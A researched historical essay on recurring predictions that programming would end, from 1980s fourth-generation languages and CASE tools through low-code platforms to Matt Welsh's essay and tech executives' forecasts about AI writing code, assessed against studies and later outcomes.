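# Predictions that programming would end, from fourth-generation languages to large language models

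## Fourth-generation languages and the promise of software without programmers

The end of programming is a prediction that people will soon make software without programmers. Authors, software vendors and executives have made it repeatedly since the early 1980s, each time about a new kind of tool: first query languages and program generators, then software for drawing designs, then visual app builders, and now large language models, which are AI systems trained on text and code. They have meant three different things by it. Some meant that people would stop writing code by hand, some that few people would still earn a living as programmers, and others that making software would stop needing special training, so that a bookkeeper could do it as readily as an engineer.

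Any of these predictions can come true without the rest. A firm could leave all its coding to a machine and still employ as many people as before to decide what the code should do and check the result. Bookkeepers could learn to build their own small programs while professionals kept writing the large ones.

A program is a set of instructions that a computer carries out. The machine accepts only numeric codes for very small operations, such as adding two numbers or copying one. Since the late 1950s, most programmers have therefore written in high-level languages such as Fortran or COBOL, which a program called a compiler translates into machine instructions. A specification is a statement of what a program must do, precise enough to build and test it. "Send every customer a monthly bill" is not precise enough, because it doesn't say what happens to a customer who has overpaid.

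People wanted to make programming accessible to more people well before the 1980s. The committee that began work on COBOL in 1959 gave it English words and sentences partly so that inexperienced programmers could use it. High-level languages helped. According to the consultant Roger Clarke, commentators estimated that programmers wrote about as many lines a day as before, but that each line accomplished more and programmers needed less skill. Employers still could not find enough programmers. Business Week was already reporting a "software crisis" over the shortage in 1966, according to The Computer Boys, a website on the history of the occupation.

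### Stating the result instead of the steps

In the 1970s vendors began to sell what they later called fourth-generation languages, or 4GLs. (The earlier generations were machine code, assembly language, which abbreviates machine code, and high-level languages.) In a 4GL the user states the wanted result, usually a report, a form or a database query, and leaves the steps to the software. The trade newsletter EDP Analyzer (1975) described the aim as eventually letting the user specify what the computer should accomplish and no longer how.

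A sales report shows the difference. In FOCUS, a reporting language of the period, a request for total sales in each region takes four short lines:

```
TABLE FILE SALES
SUM AMOUNT
BY REGION
END
```

A COBOL programmer has to describe the file, open it, sort it by region and read the first record. Then comes a loop that goes through the sales one at a time, keeps a running total, and prints that total whenever the region changes:

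```
PERFORM UNTIL END-OF-FILE = "Y"
    IF REGION NOT = LAST-REGION
        PERFORM PRINT-TOTAL
        MOVE ZERO TO REGION-TOTAL
        MOVE REGION TO LAST-REGION
    END-IF
    ADD AMOUNT TO REGION-TOTAL
    READ SALES-FILE
        AT END MOVE "Y" TO END-OF-FILE
    END-READ
END-PERFORM
PERFORM PRINT-TOTAL
```

The programmer must also remember the last line, or the report will silently omit the final region. The FOCUS user cannot make this mistake because they do not write the loop.

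The short version depends on earlier work, because somebody has to describe each field of the sales file to FOCUS. EDP Analyzer (1981) describes a case at the headquarters of the company Dart, where three support people connected FOCUS to the existing database, wrote twenty standard report programs and had terminals installed in the departments. They then trained office staff, starting with those who already had some computer experience. The course took three mornings and an afternoon, and in the last session each person made a new report. These employees produced something that had previously required a programmer, but they relied on the setup that specialists had done for them.

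Larger jobs brought other difficulties. EDP Analyzer (1983) followed a group of users who had built several small systems for their own department and then began a bigger one for analysing customer accounts. They found the coding easy, but the other work surprised them. The system needed data security, which they had not thought of, and the internal auditors had to examine it because it might one day bill customers directly. The users did not object to these requirements, but they had not known that such work was part of making software.

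### James Martin's argument from shortage

The best-known statement of the hope that software could be made without programmers is *Application development without programmers* (1982), by James Martin, a British computing consultant who had worked at IBM. It first appeared in 1981 as a report for data-processing managers, their staff and the people who used their systems. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced parts of the preface in a post with the same title. In the preface, Martin wrote that the way business programs were made had hardly changed in twenty years, and that new nonprocedural languages (those in which the user does not specify the steps) were about to change the job of everyone from the data-processing manager to the junior programmer. He expected many programmers to resist.

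Martin thought the change could not be stopped because computers kept getting cheaper and had now become cheaper than people. Buyers would install far more of them, so the number of programmers per computer would fall. He concluded that most computers "will have to work at least in part without programmers".

Martin predicted a shortage of programmers, which is nearly the opposite of predicting that nobody would want to hire them. In the preface, he claimed only that much of the work would pass to people without a programmer's training.

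The argument has a gap, because a shortage of programmers shows that people want a substitute for them but not that the substitute works. Copying programs is another way to reduce the programmer time each computer needs. A team can write one accounting package and sell it to ten thousand firms, none of which then programs anything. In *The Future of Programming*, published in the same year as Martin's book, Wasserman and Gutz (1982) forecast that cheap ready-made software for small machines would replace custom systems between the mid-1980s and the end of the century. They expected programming by users to become very common only in the early 21st century. I think their forecast was better than Martin's for the 1980s at least, since most people who bought a personal computer bought packages to run on it.

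Vendors, meanwhile, applied the new label to many products. *Application Development Tools* (1985), a report by the market research firm INPUT, quoted a complaint from E. F. Codd, who invented the relational model that most databases now use. Codd held that no one, including Martin, had properly defined the term, so any vendor could claim to sell a fourth-generation language and no one could check. INPUT agreed that the term meant nothing in the marketplace, but its companion volume on these languages, *Market Analysis*, projected growth of 32 per cent a year for the rest of the decade.

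### The Last One

The Last One, a British product of 1981, was a program generator, which is software that turns menu choices or a diagram into a program in an ordinary programming language. David Tebbutt's preview in the magazine Personal Computer World, *The Last One* (1981), introduced it as possibly the last program a human would ever write, an idea the product's name was meant to sell. Its inventor, David James, had taught himself to program after a three-day course and had spent years on an artificial intelligence system. A tyre dealer, Scotty Bambury, then paid for the work on program writing.

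A user of The Last One began by specifying the name and fields of each data file, and the length and type of each field. The software then displayed a menu of program steps, such as taking input from the keyboard, moving to the end of a file or branching to another step. The user built a flowchart by choosing steps one at a time. The software prompted for missing details, such as which field to search by or what arithmetic to do, and checked the flowchart for gaps. It then generated two versions of the program in BASIC, the common language of small computers at the time, one with the steps in the user's order and one with them rearranged for efficiency. It gave both a trial run and saved the better one. If the user later changed the layout of a file, the software regenerated every affected program.

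Tebbutt watched The Last One produce programs of 100 to 200 lines in five or six minutes, and reported no bugs in them. In a conference paper two months later, *Development of The Last One* (1981), Tebbutt wrote that the first six versions had only combined prewritten modules, and that the seventh, in September 1980, was the first to truly generate code. Britain's Department of Industry was by then paying James to get the ninth version running on a popular microcomputer.

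These are enthusiastic accounts of an unfinished product, and James was there to answer questions when Tebbutt presented the paper. Even so, they include the main reservation, which is that "bug-free" meant only that the BASIC matched the flowchart. Tebbutt acknowledged that if the user's design was wrong, the program would be wrong too, and the user would have to go back and correct the design. Anyone who picks an unconditional branch from a menu is already thinking like a programmer. Tebbutt judged that the product suited system designers and analysts, and that other people would need to work in a more disciplined way. The makers planned a second manual to teach systems analysis to complete beginners.

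Tebbutt thought that people who did nothing except coding would have to change their work, but that employment in data processing should improve because cheaper software would bring in so many new customers.

### One application, built three times

In *Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development*, Misra and Jalics (1988) of Cleveland State University tested claims about development speed by building the same application in dBase III, PC/Focus (a version of FOCUS for personal computers) and COBOL. Both 4GL versions were shorter than the COBOL version but ran clearly slower. Development was fastest in dBase III, followed by COBOL and then PC/Focus.

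Fewer lines of code therefore did not reliably mean less work. This result comes from one application, so it cannot support a general ranking of the tools.

Two objections followed within months. Sheidler (1988), in *Comments, with reply on 'Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development'*, wrote on behalf of Information Builders, the maker of PC/Focus. Misra and Jalics had said that part of the task needed a roundabout solution in that product, and Sheidler offered a solution of 31 lines, including declarations. Misra and Jalics replied that they had tried it and that it did not work. Mresse (1988), of Zurich University, questioned the set-up of the experiment in *Comments, with reply, on 'Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development'* and disputed the conclusion that 4GLs had no use. Misra and Jalics answered that they had drawn no such conclusion. They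 added that they would not accept a tool as a fourth-generation language just because it carried the label, a complaint Codd had also made. That point also limits what their own trial can show, because the poor result for PC/Focus may reflect only that product and not 4GLs in general.

### New Jersey's motor vehicle system

A much larger test was already under way in New Jersey, where the state had hired the accounting firm Price Waterhouse in 1983 to build a new computer system for its Division of Motor Vehicles, for up to $6.5 million and without competitive bids. The firm wrote it in IDEAL, a 4GL from Applied Data Research of Princeton. The system went live in ten stages between January and June 1985. By October, according to the Asbury Park Press' *Panel votes to subpoena witness in computer probe* (1985), 1.4 million transactions were waiting to enter the database, overtime was costing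 $160,000 a month, and a senior state lawyer had called the language "grossly inadequate". The police computer still showed old records for many drivers who held valid papers.

Most of what is known about the causes comes from sworn testimony in the New Jersey Assembly's *Public Hearing* (1985). The earliest warning came in the spring of 1984. Robert Meybohm, who then ran the data centre that served both the division and the state police, had technicians test IDEAL. They found that it used more computing time than other languages for the same task, and Meybohm thought it too immature for a centre that had to run day and night. He testified that he reported this to William Driscoll, the Price Waterhouse partner in charge, and Robert Kline, the division's deputy director and manager of the project. By his account, Driscoll's technical advisers expected new releases of IDEAL to fix the problem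 before the launch.

Kline had testified five days earlier that nobody in the division knew the system would fail until it was fully in place in July 1985. Meybohm had warned of a risk but had not said failure was certain, which leaves only a little room for both accounts to be true.

In late October 1984 an engineer from Applied Data Research remarked at a meeting that response times might suffer if the state connected a lot of terminals. Price Waterhouse, which had by then finished about half of the programs, brought its load tests forward, and in November and December the division's staff stayed in the evenings to enter transactions. The system processed licences and registrations correctly but slowly. Meybohm recalled that fewer than one transaction in ten finished within ten seconds, against a target of under five seconds. John Singel, Price Waterhouse's technical adviser, remembered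 better results, with up to 150 terminals connected and, in at least one test, close to the expected volume of work. Singel said an unusual property of IDEAL had misled the firm. It slowed down much more with the number of terminals than with the number of transactions.

Joseph Farrelly, director of research and development at Applied Data Research, defended the choice of IDEAL for most of the system. He said the busiest parts, perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the programs, should have been in COBOL, and claimed to have told Price Waterhouse so from late September 1984. Singel denied that Applied Data Research had given any such advice beyond the October remark about terminals. The company did not put this advice in writing until February 1985, in a letter to the state's computing office. Both firms had money and reputation at stake, and the documents do not show who said what before then.

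They nearly agreed on the repair. About twenty Price Waterhouse staff were recoding the overnight programs in COBOL, beginning with the two that updated registrations and titles. Singel did not plan to convert everything, because a handful of programs used most of the machine's time. A program that ran for three minutes was probably better left in IDEAL, which was easier to maintain and change.

That agreement helps separate IDEAL's faults from management's. IDEAL used a lot of computing power and performed poorly with many terminals, which would have hurt any team that used it for the whole system. The other problems were management failures. Price Waterhouse continued despite the data centre's warning and didn't test under load until half the code was written, and the system launched in January even though its response times were doubtful. The state had also dropped an earlier four-year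 plan under which its own computing staff would have led the work. It gave the project to the division instead, under a manager who lacked the background for it, as the head of the state computing office agreed. The project was rushed because of new insurance laws. Using COBOL would probably have spared New Jersey the slow responses, but not the management failures.

The system still needed professional programmers, who wrote it in IDEAL and rewrote parts of it in COBOL. The state tested whether these programmers could use a 4GL in place of a high-level language for a system under heavy load, and in 1985 they could do so for only part of it.

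### What lasted

Butler Cox, a London consultancy, gathered broader evidence of professional use from its clients' projects. Woodward (1989), in *Trends in Systems Development Among PEP Members*, analysed 344 projects from 1985 to 1988, most of them British. Some 4GL projects were highly productive, and Woodward advised clients to persist with the languages. Yet COBOL still dominated, and the use of 4GLs had not changed significantly over the period. Companies had years of older programs to keep running, and the work of maintaining these offset the gains on new projects. Woodward warned that the figures were not always statistically significant and that cause and effect were hard to tell apart. The sample also excluded projects of less than ten person-months, which left out all the small reports that office staff were making for themselves.

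It was in those small jobs that the idea did best. SQL, the query language that grew out of Codd's relational model, is still the ordinary way to question a database, and the sales report above fits on one line of it:

```
SELECT region, SUM(amount) FROM sales GROUP BY region
```

Report builders and form designers became standard parts of business software. Professionals used them too and stopped writing a good deal of routine code, so the prediction that people would stop writing code by hand came true for one layer of the work, but not for the programs underneath and around it. The occupation did not shrink away as predicted, and in the late 1990s employers were again complaining that they could not find enough programmers. People like the staff at Dart could produce a report without special training if someone else had put the data in order, but they still needed training to work out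 what a whole system should do, who might see its data and what would happen when a thousand people used it at once. Fred Brooks argued in the 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet" that this had always been the hard part of software. The makers of CASE tools, software for drawing a system's design as diagrams, set out to mechanise it next.

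## CASE tools and no-code platforms

CASE stands for computer-aided software engineering, by analogy with the computer-aided design that other engineers already used. Butler Cox (1987) traced the term to a US Department of Defense effort to support complex real-time software, and noted that vendors had recently begun to sell CASE products to ordinary business computing departments. In the 1970s the American consultant Edward Yourdon and others developed structured methods, which include standard diagrams for laying out a large system before anyone writes code. People drew these diagrams on paper before CASE tools took over the job. Rosenblatt (1997) recounts in *Death March author Ed Yourdon admits he was wrong* that early CASE tools only drew and annotated the diagrams. Tools that generated code from them came out in the mid to late 1980s.

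### From a diagram to a database

An entity diagram has a box for each kind of thing a business keeps records about, and lines for the relations between them. Suppose a designer draws one box for customers and one for orders, and joins them with a line meaning that every order belongs to exactly one customer. Once the designer has listed the fields in each box, a CASE tool can generate the database tables:

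```
CREATE TABLE CUSTOMER (
    CUSTOMER_ID   INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
    NAME          VARCHAR(60) NOT NULL,
    CREDIT_LIMIT  DECIMAL(9,2)
);
CREATE TABLE ORDERS (
    ORDER_ID      INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
    CUSTOMER_ID   INTEGER NOT NULL REFERENCES CUSTOMER,
    AMOUNT        DECIMAL(9,2) NOT NULL
);
```

A tool with a code generator can also produce a screen for entering orders and the COBOL behind it, including a check that the customer exists:

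```
EXEC SQL
    SELECT NAME INTO :CUST-NAME
    FROM CUSTOMER
    WHERE CUSTOMER_ID = :ORDER-CUSTOMER-ID
END-EXEC
IF SQLCODE = 100
    MOVE "No such customer" TO SCREEN-MESSAGE
END-IF
```

All of this follows from two boxes, a line and a list of fields, and it saves a programmer a lot of dull typing. But the diagram doesn't show what the company does when an order exceeds the customer's credit limit. The clerk might have to refuse it, or a manager might be able to approve it, perhaps only for long-standing customers. Some products let the designer add such rules in the product's own language, but this was still programming.

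If the company later decides that two customers may share an order, the designer can redraw the line and generate new tables in minutes, but somebody still has to decide who owes what on the orders already in the old tables.

### Promises and a student experiment

The consultant Carma McClure stated the ambition in the title of a 1989 book, *CASE Is Software Automation*. According to *The Benefits of CASE* (Jones, 1991), a report for Butler Cox's clients, suppliers' claims ranged from tenfold gains in productivity to applications with no errors. A tenfold gain would have let a firm do the same work with far fewer programmers, but neither claim amounted to a prediction that programming would end. Butler Cox (1988) had already warned that the state of the art was "much more modest" than the publicity.

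Granger and Pick (1991), in *Computer-Aided Software Engineering's Impact on the Software Development Process*, tested one of the tools on students in a course at the University of Cincinnati. Eleven teams of three or four students had ten weeks to write the same program, a "pretty printer" that tidies the layout of Pascal code. Seven teams took the course in spring 1989 without a CASE tool. The other four took it that autumn and had to design their programs with Excelerator, then the most widely used CASE product, but still wrote the Pascal code themselves.

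A senior student who did not know which teams had used Excelerator scored the programs against 24 requirements. The CASE teams earned between 44 and 75 per cent of the marks. Three of the other teams earned about 33 per cent, and the remaining four got nothing because their programs crashed. The CASE teams also ran their programs fewer times, an average of 536 against 1,023 for the other teams.

That is a large difference, but it may not all be due to Excelerator. Four teams are very few, and the groups took the course in different terms. By autumn the instructor had taught the project once before, though Granger and Pick thought any improvement in the teaching would have been marginal. A team also lost all its marks for a crash, however much of the program it had finished. The spring teams had drawn their diagrams with an ordinary charting program and checked them by hand, so the experiment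 mainly tested whether automatic checking of a design helps, which it probably does. However, the instructor had written out the requirements in detail, so the teams didn't have to find out what a customer wanted.

### CASE in companies

Jones surveyed Butler Cox's clients and received 80 replies from 75 organisations. Of those who replied, 88 per cent made some use of CASE, but on average it supported only 27 per cent of their development work. For 70 per cent of them, the benefits were lower than expected.

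Jones also had figures from finished projects, which matter more because they do not depend on anyone's impressions. They measure output in function points, which count what a program does for its users, regardless of its length. The 320 projects with CASE tools produced nearly 10 per cent fewer function points per person-month than the 507 without them, but testers and users found about 10 per cent fewer errors in the CASE projects.

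The results behind this average differed by kind of tool. Thirty projects with code generators delivered at least 55 per cent more per person-month than the projects without CASE. Eight projects that used only analysis and design tools, a category that includes Excelerator, delivered about 25 per cent less. Eight projects is a small sample, and companies had chosen which projects got which tools. The pattern still fits the example of customers and orders: generating routine code saved work, while drawing the design on a screen left the analyst with as much to find out as before and added the work of entering it into the tool. Jones acknowledged that better designs might have suited the business better, a benefit the figures did not measure.

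Many firms bought CASE tools and hardly used them. *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption* (Kemerer, 1992) cites a study which found that, a year after firms introduced CASE tools and techniques, 70 per cent of them were never used, 25 per cent were used by only one group, and 5 per cent were widely used. The article doesn't explain how the study chose its firms, so the figures are only a rough guide. *The illusory diffusion of innovation* (Fichman and Kemerer, 1999) reports a very pronounced gap between buying CASE tools and using them, larger than the gap for 4GLs.

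Kemerer's partial explanation was that a team's first project with a new tool usually goes worse than its last one with the old methods. Managers often did not plan for this dip and might abandon the tool before its benefits appeared. One trade report advised them to expect half the normal productivity for six months, normal productivity for the next six, and gains of 30 to 50 per cent after that. No published data supported this or any other estimate of the learning curve. Even if the report was right, the eventual gain was far less than tenfold.

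The best field evidence comes from *The effective use of automated application development tools* (Guinan, Cooprider and Sawyer, 1997), which followed more than 100 projects at 15 large companies in the United States and Canada over four years and reported results for the 57 that were completed. Heavier use of CASE tools had no direct effect on labour cost or users' satisfaction, and projects that relied more on the tools for building and testing were more likely to finish late. The study measured lateness against the team's own estimate, so part of the effect may come from managers who believed the advertising and set early dates.

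Teams that already used structured methods performed better with the tools, according to managers who had a stake in the result. Guinan and colleagues describe this in their introduction as a 50 per cent improvement in performance. The figure seems to come from a different kind of result, that tools and methods together accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in those managers' ratings. It does not mean that anyone worked 50 per cent faster. The researchers concluded that the tools added to the chaos in teams without an orderly way of working.

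By then programmers were taking up object-oriented languages, which organise a program differently from the older diagrams. Rosenblatt reports that a $200 or so add-on for the drawing program Visio offered much of what the diagram-only products did. Code generators and database design tools survived as aids for professionals. McMurtrey, Teng and colleagues (2000), in *Current utilization of CASE technology*, still considered CASE a viable option, though it had not been the "silver bullet" it was billed as.

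### Yourdon's forecast and its reversal

Yourdon, whose methods many of these tools supported, made the bleakest forecast of the period in his book *Decline and Fall of the American Programmer* (1992). It predicted massive unemployment among American programmers, systems analysts and software engineers by the end of the decade. An article in Communications of the ACM, also called *The Decline and Fall of the American Programmer*, quotes his reason: "international competition will put American programmers out of work". Yourdon ruled out more advanced computers and users writing their own programs as causes. He therefore expected the occupation to shrink in the United States as people elsewhere did the same work for less.

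Yourdon reversed his prediction four years later in *Rise and Resurrection of the American Programmer*. According to Rosenblatt, the sequel revisits the earlier book's claims and tries to explain why the American software industry had boomed instead. In particular, Yourdon admitted he had wrongly assumed that programmers did not need to communicate well and so could work just as easily from the other side of the world. Worry about offshoring returned after the dot-com crash, when Datamation announced another Yourdon book on the subject, *Outsource*.

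### Low-code and no-code platforms

A different forecast from the same years was that professionals in most fields would use programming as a tool without calling themselves programmers. *Software's Chronic Crisis* (Gibbs, 1994) attributes it to Laszlo Belady, who directed a Mitsubishi research laboratory. Vendors of low-code and no-code platforms aim at these professionals. The platforms let users assemble applications from ready-made visual parts, with little or no written code. The research firm Forrester introduced the name "low-code" in 2014, when some of the products were already more than ten years old.

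An approval form for purchases is a typical use. An office manager drags boxes for the item, the supplier and the amount onto a page, and the platform creates a table to store the answers. The manager then draws the route that a request takes. One rule, which looks much like a spreadsheet formula, picks the person who must approve it:

```
If(Amount > 1000, "Department head", "Line manager")
```

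The platform also provides sign-in, e-mail notices and a phone version, so the form can be in use the same afternoon. The 4GL reports of the 1980s, by contrast, required specialists to prepare the data and install the terminals.

Problems arise in cases the manager hasn't thought of. A department head may be asked to approve their own request, or an employee may split a purchase of 1,200 into two of 600 to avoid the rule. The manager can add a branch for each case, but after thirty branches the drawing is as hard to follow as a program and often harder to test. If the approved purchase also has to go into an old accounting system and the platform has no ready-made connection to it, a programmer has to write one.

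Professional users run into similar limits. In *An Empirical Study of Developer Discussions on Low-Code Software Development Challenges* (2021), Alamin, Malakar and colleagues sorted questions about nine platforms from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. More than 40 per cent concerned customisation, which means getting a ready-made part to do something slightly different. People who post there are mostly programmers who have run into a problem, so the study cannot show how often something simple, such as a form built by an office manager, works without trouble.

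### Forecasts that are hard to check

The research firm Gartner made the most quoted forecasts about low-code and no-code platforms. In 2019 it predicted that low-code would account for more than 65 per cent of application development activity by 2024. In 2021 it predicted that enterprises would use low-code or no-code technologies for 70 per cent of their new applications by 2025, up from less than 25 per cent in 2020.

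Both dates have passed, and neither forecast can be properly checked. Nobody counts the new applications that enterprises develop, and it is unclear whether a purchase form that ten people use should count the same as a bank's payment system. "Use" is also vague, since a large hand-coded program would qualify if it had one low-code screen. In the 2019 version, "activity" could mean hours, money or projects.

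The platforms came into wide use. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in July 2024 that the company's Power Platform had 48 million monthly users, up 40 per cent in a year. That figure does not separate people who build applications from those who only fill in forms, and it does not show what share of new software is built on such platforms.

Neither forecast implied that programmers would disappear, because a professional who builds with a low-code product counts towards both percentages. Gartner came closer to implying this in another 2021 forecast, which said that people who were not technology professionals would build 80 per cent of technology products and services by 2024. That figure is very hard to believe if it covers only products and services that companies sell or depend on, though it may have been true decades earlier if every spreadsheet with formulas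 counts as a product.

Chris Wanstrath, then chief executive of GitHub, where programmers store and share code, went further at the company's 2017 conference, saying, "The future of coding is no coding at all." His forecast was about writing code by hand, and he made no claim about the number of software jobs. He gave no date, so the forecast could not be proved wrong.

Large language models have since changed what the platforms are for. In June 2025 the website builder Wix bought Base44, a roughly six-month-old company whose product builds applications from a conversation, for about $80 million. That October Microsoft announced App Builder, a similar tool for office staff inside its Copilot assistant. The office manager can now describe the purchase form in a paragraph instead of dragging boxes, which used to be the main attraction. A model can also generate a question about what should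 happen when the approver and the requester are the same person, which a 1980s menu included only if its designer had put it there. Models can often write the missing connection to the accounting system too. The platform still supplies the sign-in, permissions and access to company data, which generated programs need as much as handwritten ones.

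## Matt Welsh's essay and the executives' predictions

The computer scientist Matt Welsh published "The End of Programming" in the magazine Communications of the ACM in January 2023. Large language models could already produce text and code from instructions in ordinary language, but hardly anyone used coding agents, which are models that can also read a codebase, change it, run it and correct their own errors over many steps. Welsh expected far more than the best-known tool of the time, GitHub Copilot, which suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed.

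The essay claims that trained models will replace most software. It also claims that AI will write whatever ordinary programs people still need, with humans supervising at best. Readers often treat these two claims as one.

The sales report from the 1980s shows the difference between models replacing software and AI writing it. A model that replaced the software would itself work out total sales by region from the records each time a manager asked. If AI wrote the software instead, the model would produce the one-line SQL query once, and the database would run it every month.

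Welsh, a former Harvard professor and Google engineering director, argued mainly from the speed of progress. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E had improved enormously in the 15 months between its first two versions, and working in AI had taught him how easy it is to underestimate larger models. He also drew a historical comparison with early computer scientists, who thought that everyone in the field would need to understand semiconductors and binary arithmetic. Most people who write software today have little idea how a processor works, and he expected programming to become specialist knowledge in the same way. This comparison gives more support to the prediction that AI will write programs than to the prediction that it will replace them, since software still runs on processors.

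Welsh said he would be amazed if universities still built computer science around programming and algorithms in 30 years, or even 10. He was bolder in his slides for a talk that May, *Large language models and the end of programming* (2023), which gave the lifespan of computer science as 1959 to 2030. He also had a commercial interest in the prediction, as chief executive and co-founder of Fixie, a startup building AI tools for software teams. Partway through the talk, he pitched its platform.

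### Twelve cents a day

The slides also compare the cost of an engineer with that of a model. Welsh put a software engineer's salary and benefits at $312,000 a year, or $1,200 per working day, and assumed that an engineer adds about 100 lines of code a day. A line takes about ten tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies price text, and OpenAI's GPT-3 cost two cents per thousand tokens. Welsh concluded that a model could do an engineer's daily work for $0.12.

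Those figures multiply to two cents, not twelve, though the error hardly matters next to $1,200. More importantly, the estimate covers only the finished lines of code. A model also has to read the existing code and discard failed attempts, and somebody has to decide what to build. Welsh's "software team of the future" still had two people, a product manager and a code reviewer, and the twelve cents doesn't include their pay.

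### How the two claims have fared

As of December 2026, trained models have not replaced most software, but they have taken over some jobs for which nobody could write a good program. In Communications of the ACM's *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding* (2025), Welsh, by then at the data company Palantir, gave the example of summarising an article. He said a roomful of the world's best computer scientists could not write down a procedure for this, but language models do it every day. He still expected people to instruct computers as they instruct each other, by stating a goal and leaving the steps open.

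For payroll or a sales report, however, an ordinary program is cheap to run, gives the same answer every time and can be tested before anyone relies on it. So far, models have greatly increased the number of such programs. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, GitHub received about one billion commits (saved sets of changes to code) in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. Many commits are trivial, so the amount of useful software has not grown fourteenfold, but the increase makes it hard to believe that people are giving up programs. Welsh allowed until at least 2030, so he could still be right.

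The claim that AI would write the remaining programs has held up much better. Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before it launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had by January 2026 written no code himself for more than two months. The database developer Paul Dix pointed out in *The end of programming* (2026) that these people have the best models and few limits on using them, and guessed that everyone else was about a year behind. At the leading laboratories, at least, Welsh's prediction came true well before he expected.

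The May 2023 slides also promised that AI would open computing to anyone who could express themselves in ordinary language. The closest thing to this in practice is vibe coding, a term that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined in February 2025. A vibe coder describes the program, runs whatever the model produces and pastes any error message back in, without reading the code. Karpathy wrote that it "mostly works", and that when the model couldn't fix an error, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. As an expert, he could have read the code if he had needed to, unlike an office manager.

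### What the executives predicted

Executives have made shorter predictions, mostly with nearer deadlines. The earliest came from Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, which makes the chips on which most large models run. According to the company, he told a summit in Dubai in February 2024 that the old advice to study computer science was almost exactly wrong. Mark Zuckerberg made his prediction on a podcast in January 2025, quoted in Fortune (2025). Marc Benioff made his on an earnings call, quoted in TechRadar's *Salesforce CEO says no plans to hire more engineers*.

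Dario Amodei gave two deadlines in one answer in March 2025, according to the transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. *We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do* (Rahul M, 2026) reports his later forecast, made at Davos. Elon Musk's remark, which NDTV quoted, circulated widely in June 2026. Allwork.Space's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Coding Obsolete* (2026) traced it to a staff meeting at his AI company, xAI.

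| Speaker, and what the company sells | Date | Claim | Deadline | Which end of programming | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia (AI chips) | February 2024 | Nvidia's job is to create technology "that nobody has to program" | None | Making software needs no special training | Cannot be scored |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta (advertising, AI products) | January 2025 | Meta and others will "probably" have an AI that is "a sort of mid-level engineer" | End of 2025 | People stop writing code by hand, in part | Cannot be scored, since he named no test |
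| Marc Benioff, Salesforce (business software, AI agents) | Early 2025 | "We're not going to hire any new engineers this year" | End of 2025 | The occupation shrinks, at one company | Number of engineers flat |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (Claude models) | March 2025 | AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | People stop writing code by hand | Almost certainly missed for the industry; roughly right for Anthropic, probably late |
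| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | People stop writing code by hand | Missed for the industry; close at Anthropic |
| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | AI "might" do "most, maybe all" of a software engineer's work, end to end | January 2027 | People stop writing code by hand and, by implication, the occupation shrinks | Open |
| Elon Musk, xAI (Grok models) | Reported June 2026 | "You don't even bother doing coding" | "Maybe" end of 2026 | People stop writing code by hand | Open, but very unlikely |

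All five run companies that gain when customers believe in AI. That doesn't make them wrong, and Amodei had better information than almost anyone about how fast the models were improving. Their hedges matter more for scoring the predictions. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, hedged the most. Windows Central quotes him saying that most developers might not be coding in 24 months "or some amount of time", so his prediction has no fixed date after which it could be scored as wrong.

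Benioff had been less definite at first. ITPro quotes him telling a podcast that Salesforce was "seriously debating" whether to hire anyone in engineering. In May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he said that the company had employed about 15,000 engineers for around two years, while its total headcount had risen slowly as it hired salespeople. Some engineers leave a staff that large every year, so the steady number probably means that Salesforce kept hiring replacements. Its need for engineers had stopped growing, which is a much smaller change than the end of programming as an occupation.

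Amodei did not say in March 2025 whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, his prediction for September was almost certainly wrong. Even Google, which was well ahead of most companies in AI, had reported in late 2024 that AI generated about a quarter of its new code. If he meant Anthropic's, he was roughly right, though probably some months early.

In the same answer, he said that programmers would still specify what the app was for, make the overall design decisions, fit the new code to existing code and judge whether the design was secure. He thought that this would make them more productive for a while, and that AI would eventually take over those tasks too. The Davos forecast is about that later stage. Anthropic's own account in June, about five months into the period, still had people choosing the goals and reviewing the results, and described large gaps in Claude's judgement about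 which goals to pursue. "Most" may come true inside Anthropic by January, depending on how one counts, but "all" looks unlikely.

Musk's prediction differs from the others because he expects source code itself to disappear. He said that AI would produce the binary, the numeric instructions that a processor runs, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk* (2026) quotes him calling traditional coding "an intermediate step". With less than four weeks of the year left, coding agents still write Python, Rust and JavaScript, with good reason. A compiler reliably turns source code into a binary with very little computation and catches many errors. People and other models can also read source code to check it.

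### What a share of code counts

Anthropic's figure is the share of lines merged into its production code that it can attribute to Claude. Its leaders' public estimates of 90 per cent or more also include scripts and experimental code, much of which never reaches a product. The lower figure is cautious in that the attribution system misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines not credited to Claude include files that other software generated. People therefore typed less than 20 per cent of the lines, though Anthropic does not say how much less.

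Even an exact figure would be a poor measure of how much work people have left. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines a day, then has an agent write another 900 lines of tests and small tools that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. AI now writes 90 per cent of the code, but the engineer writes as much as before. Some of this has happened at Anthropic, where Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of error in April 2026. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years.

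The other difficulty is that writing code is only part of the job. An engineer might spend two days of a five-day week writing code and the other three finding out what users need, designing, reviewing and dealing with failures. If an agent instantly wrote 90 per cent of the code, the engineer would save 1.8 days and finish the week's work in 3.2, a little over one and a half times as fast. Checking the agent's code could take up much of the time saved.

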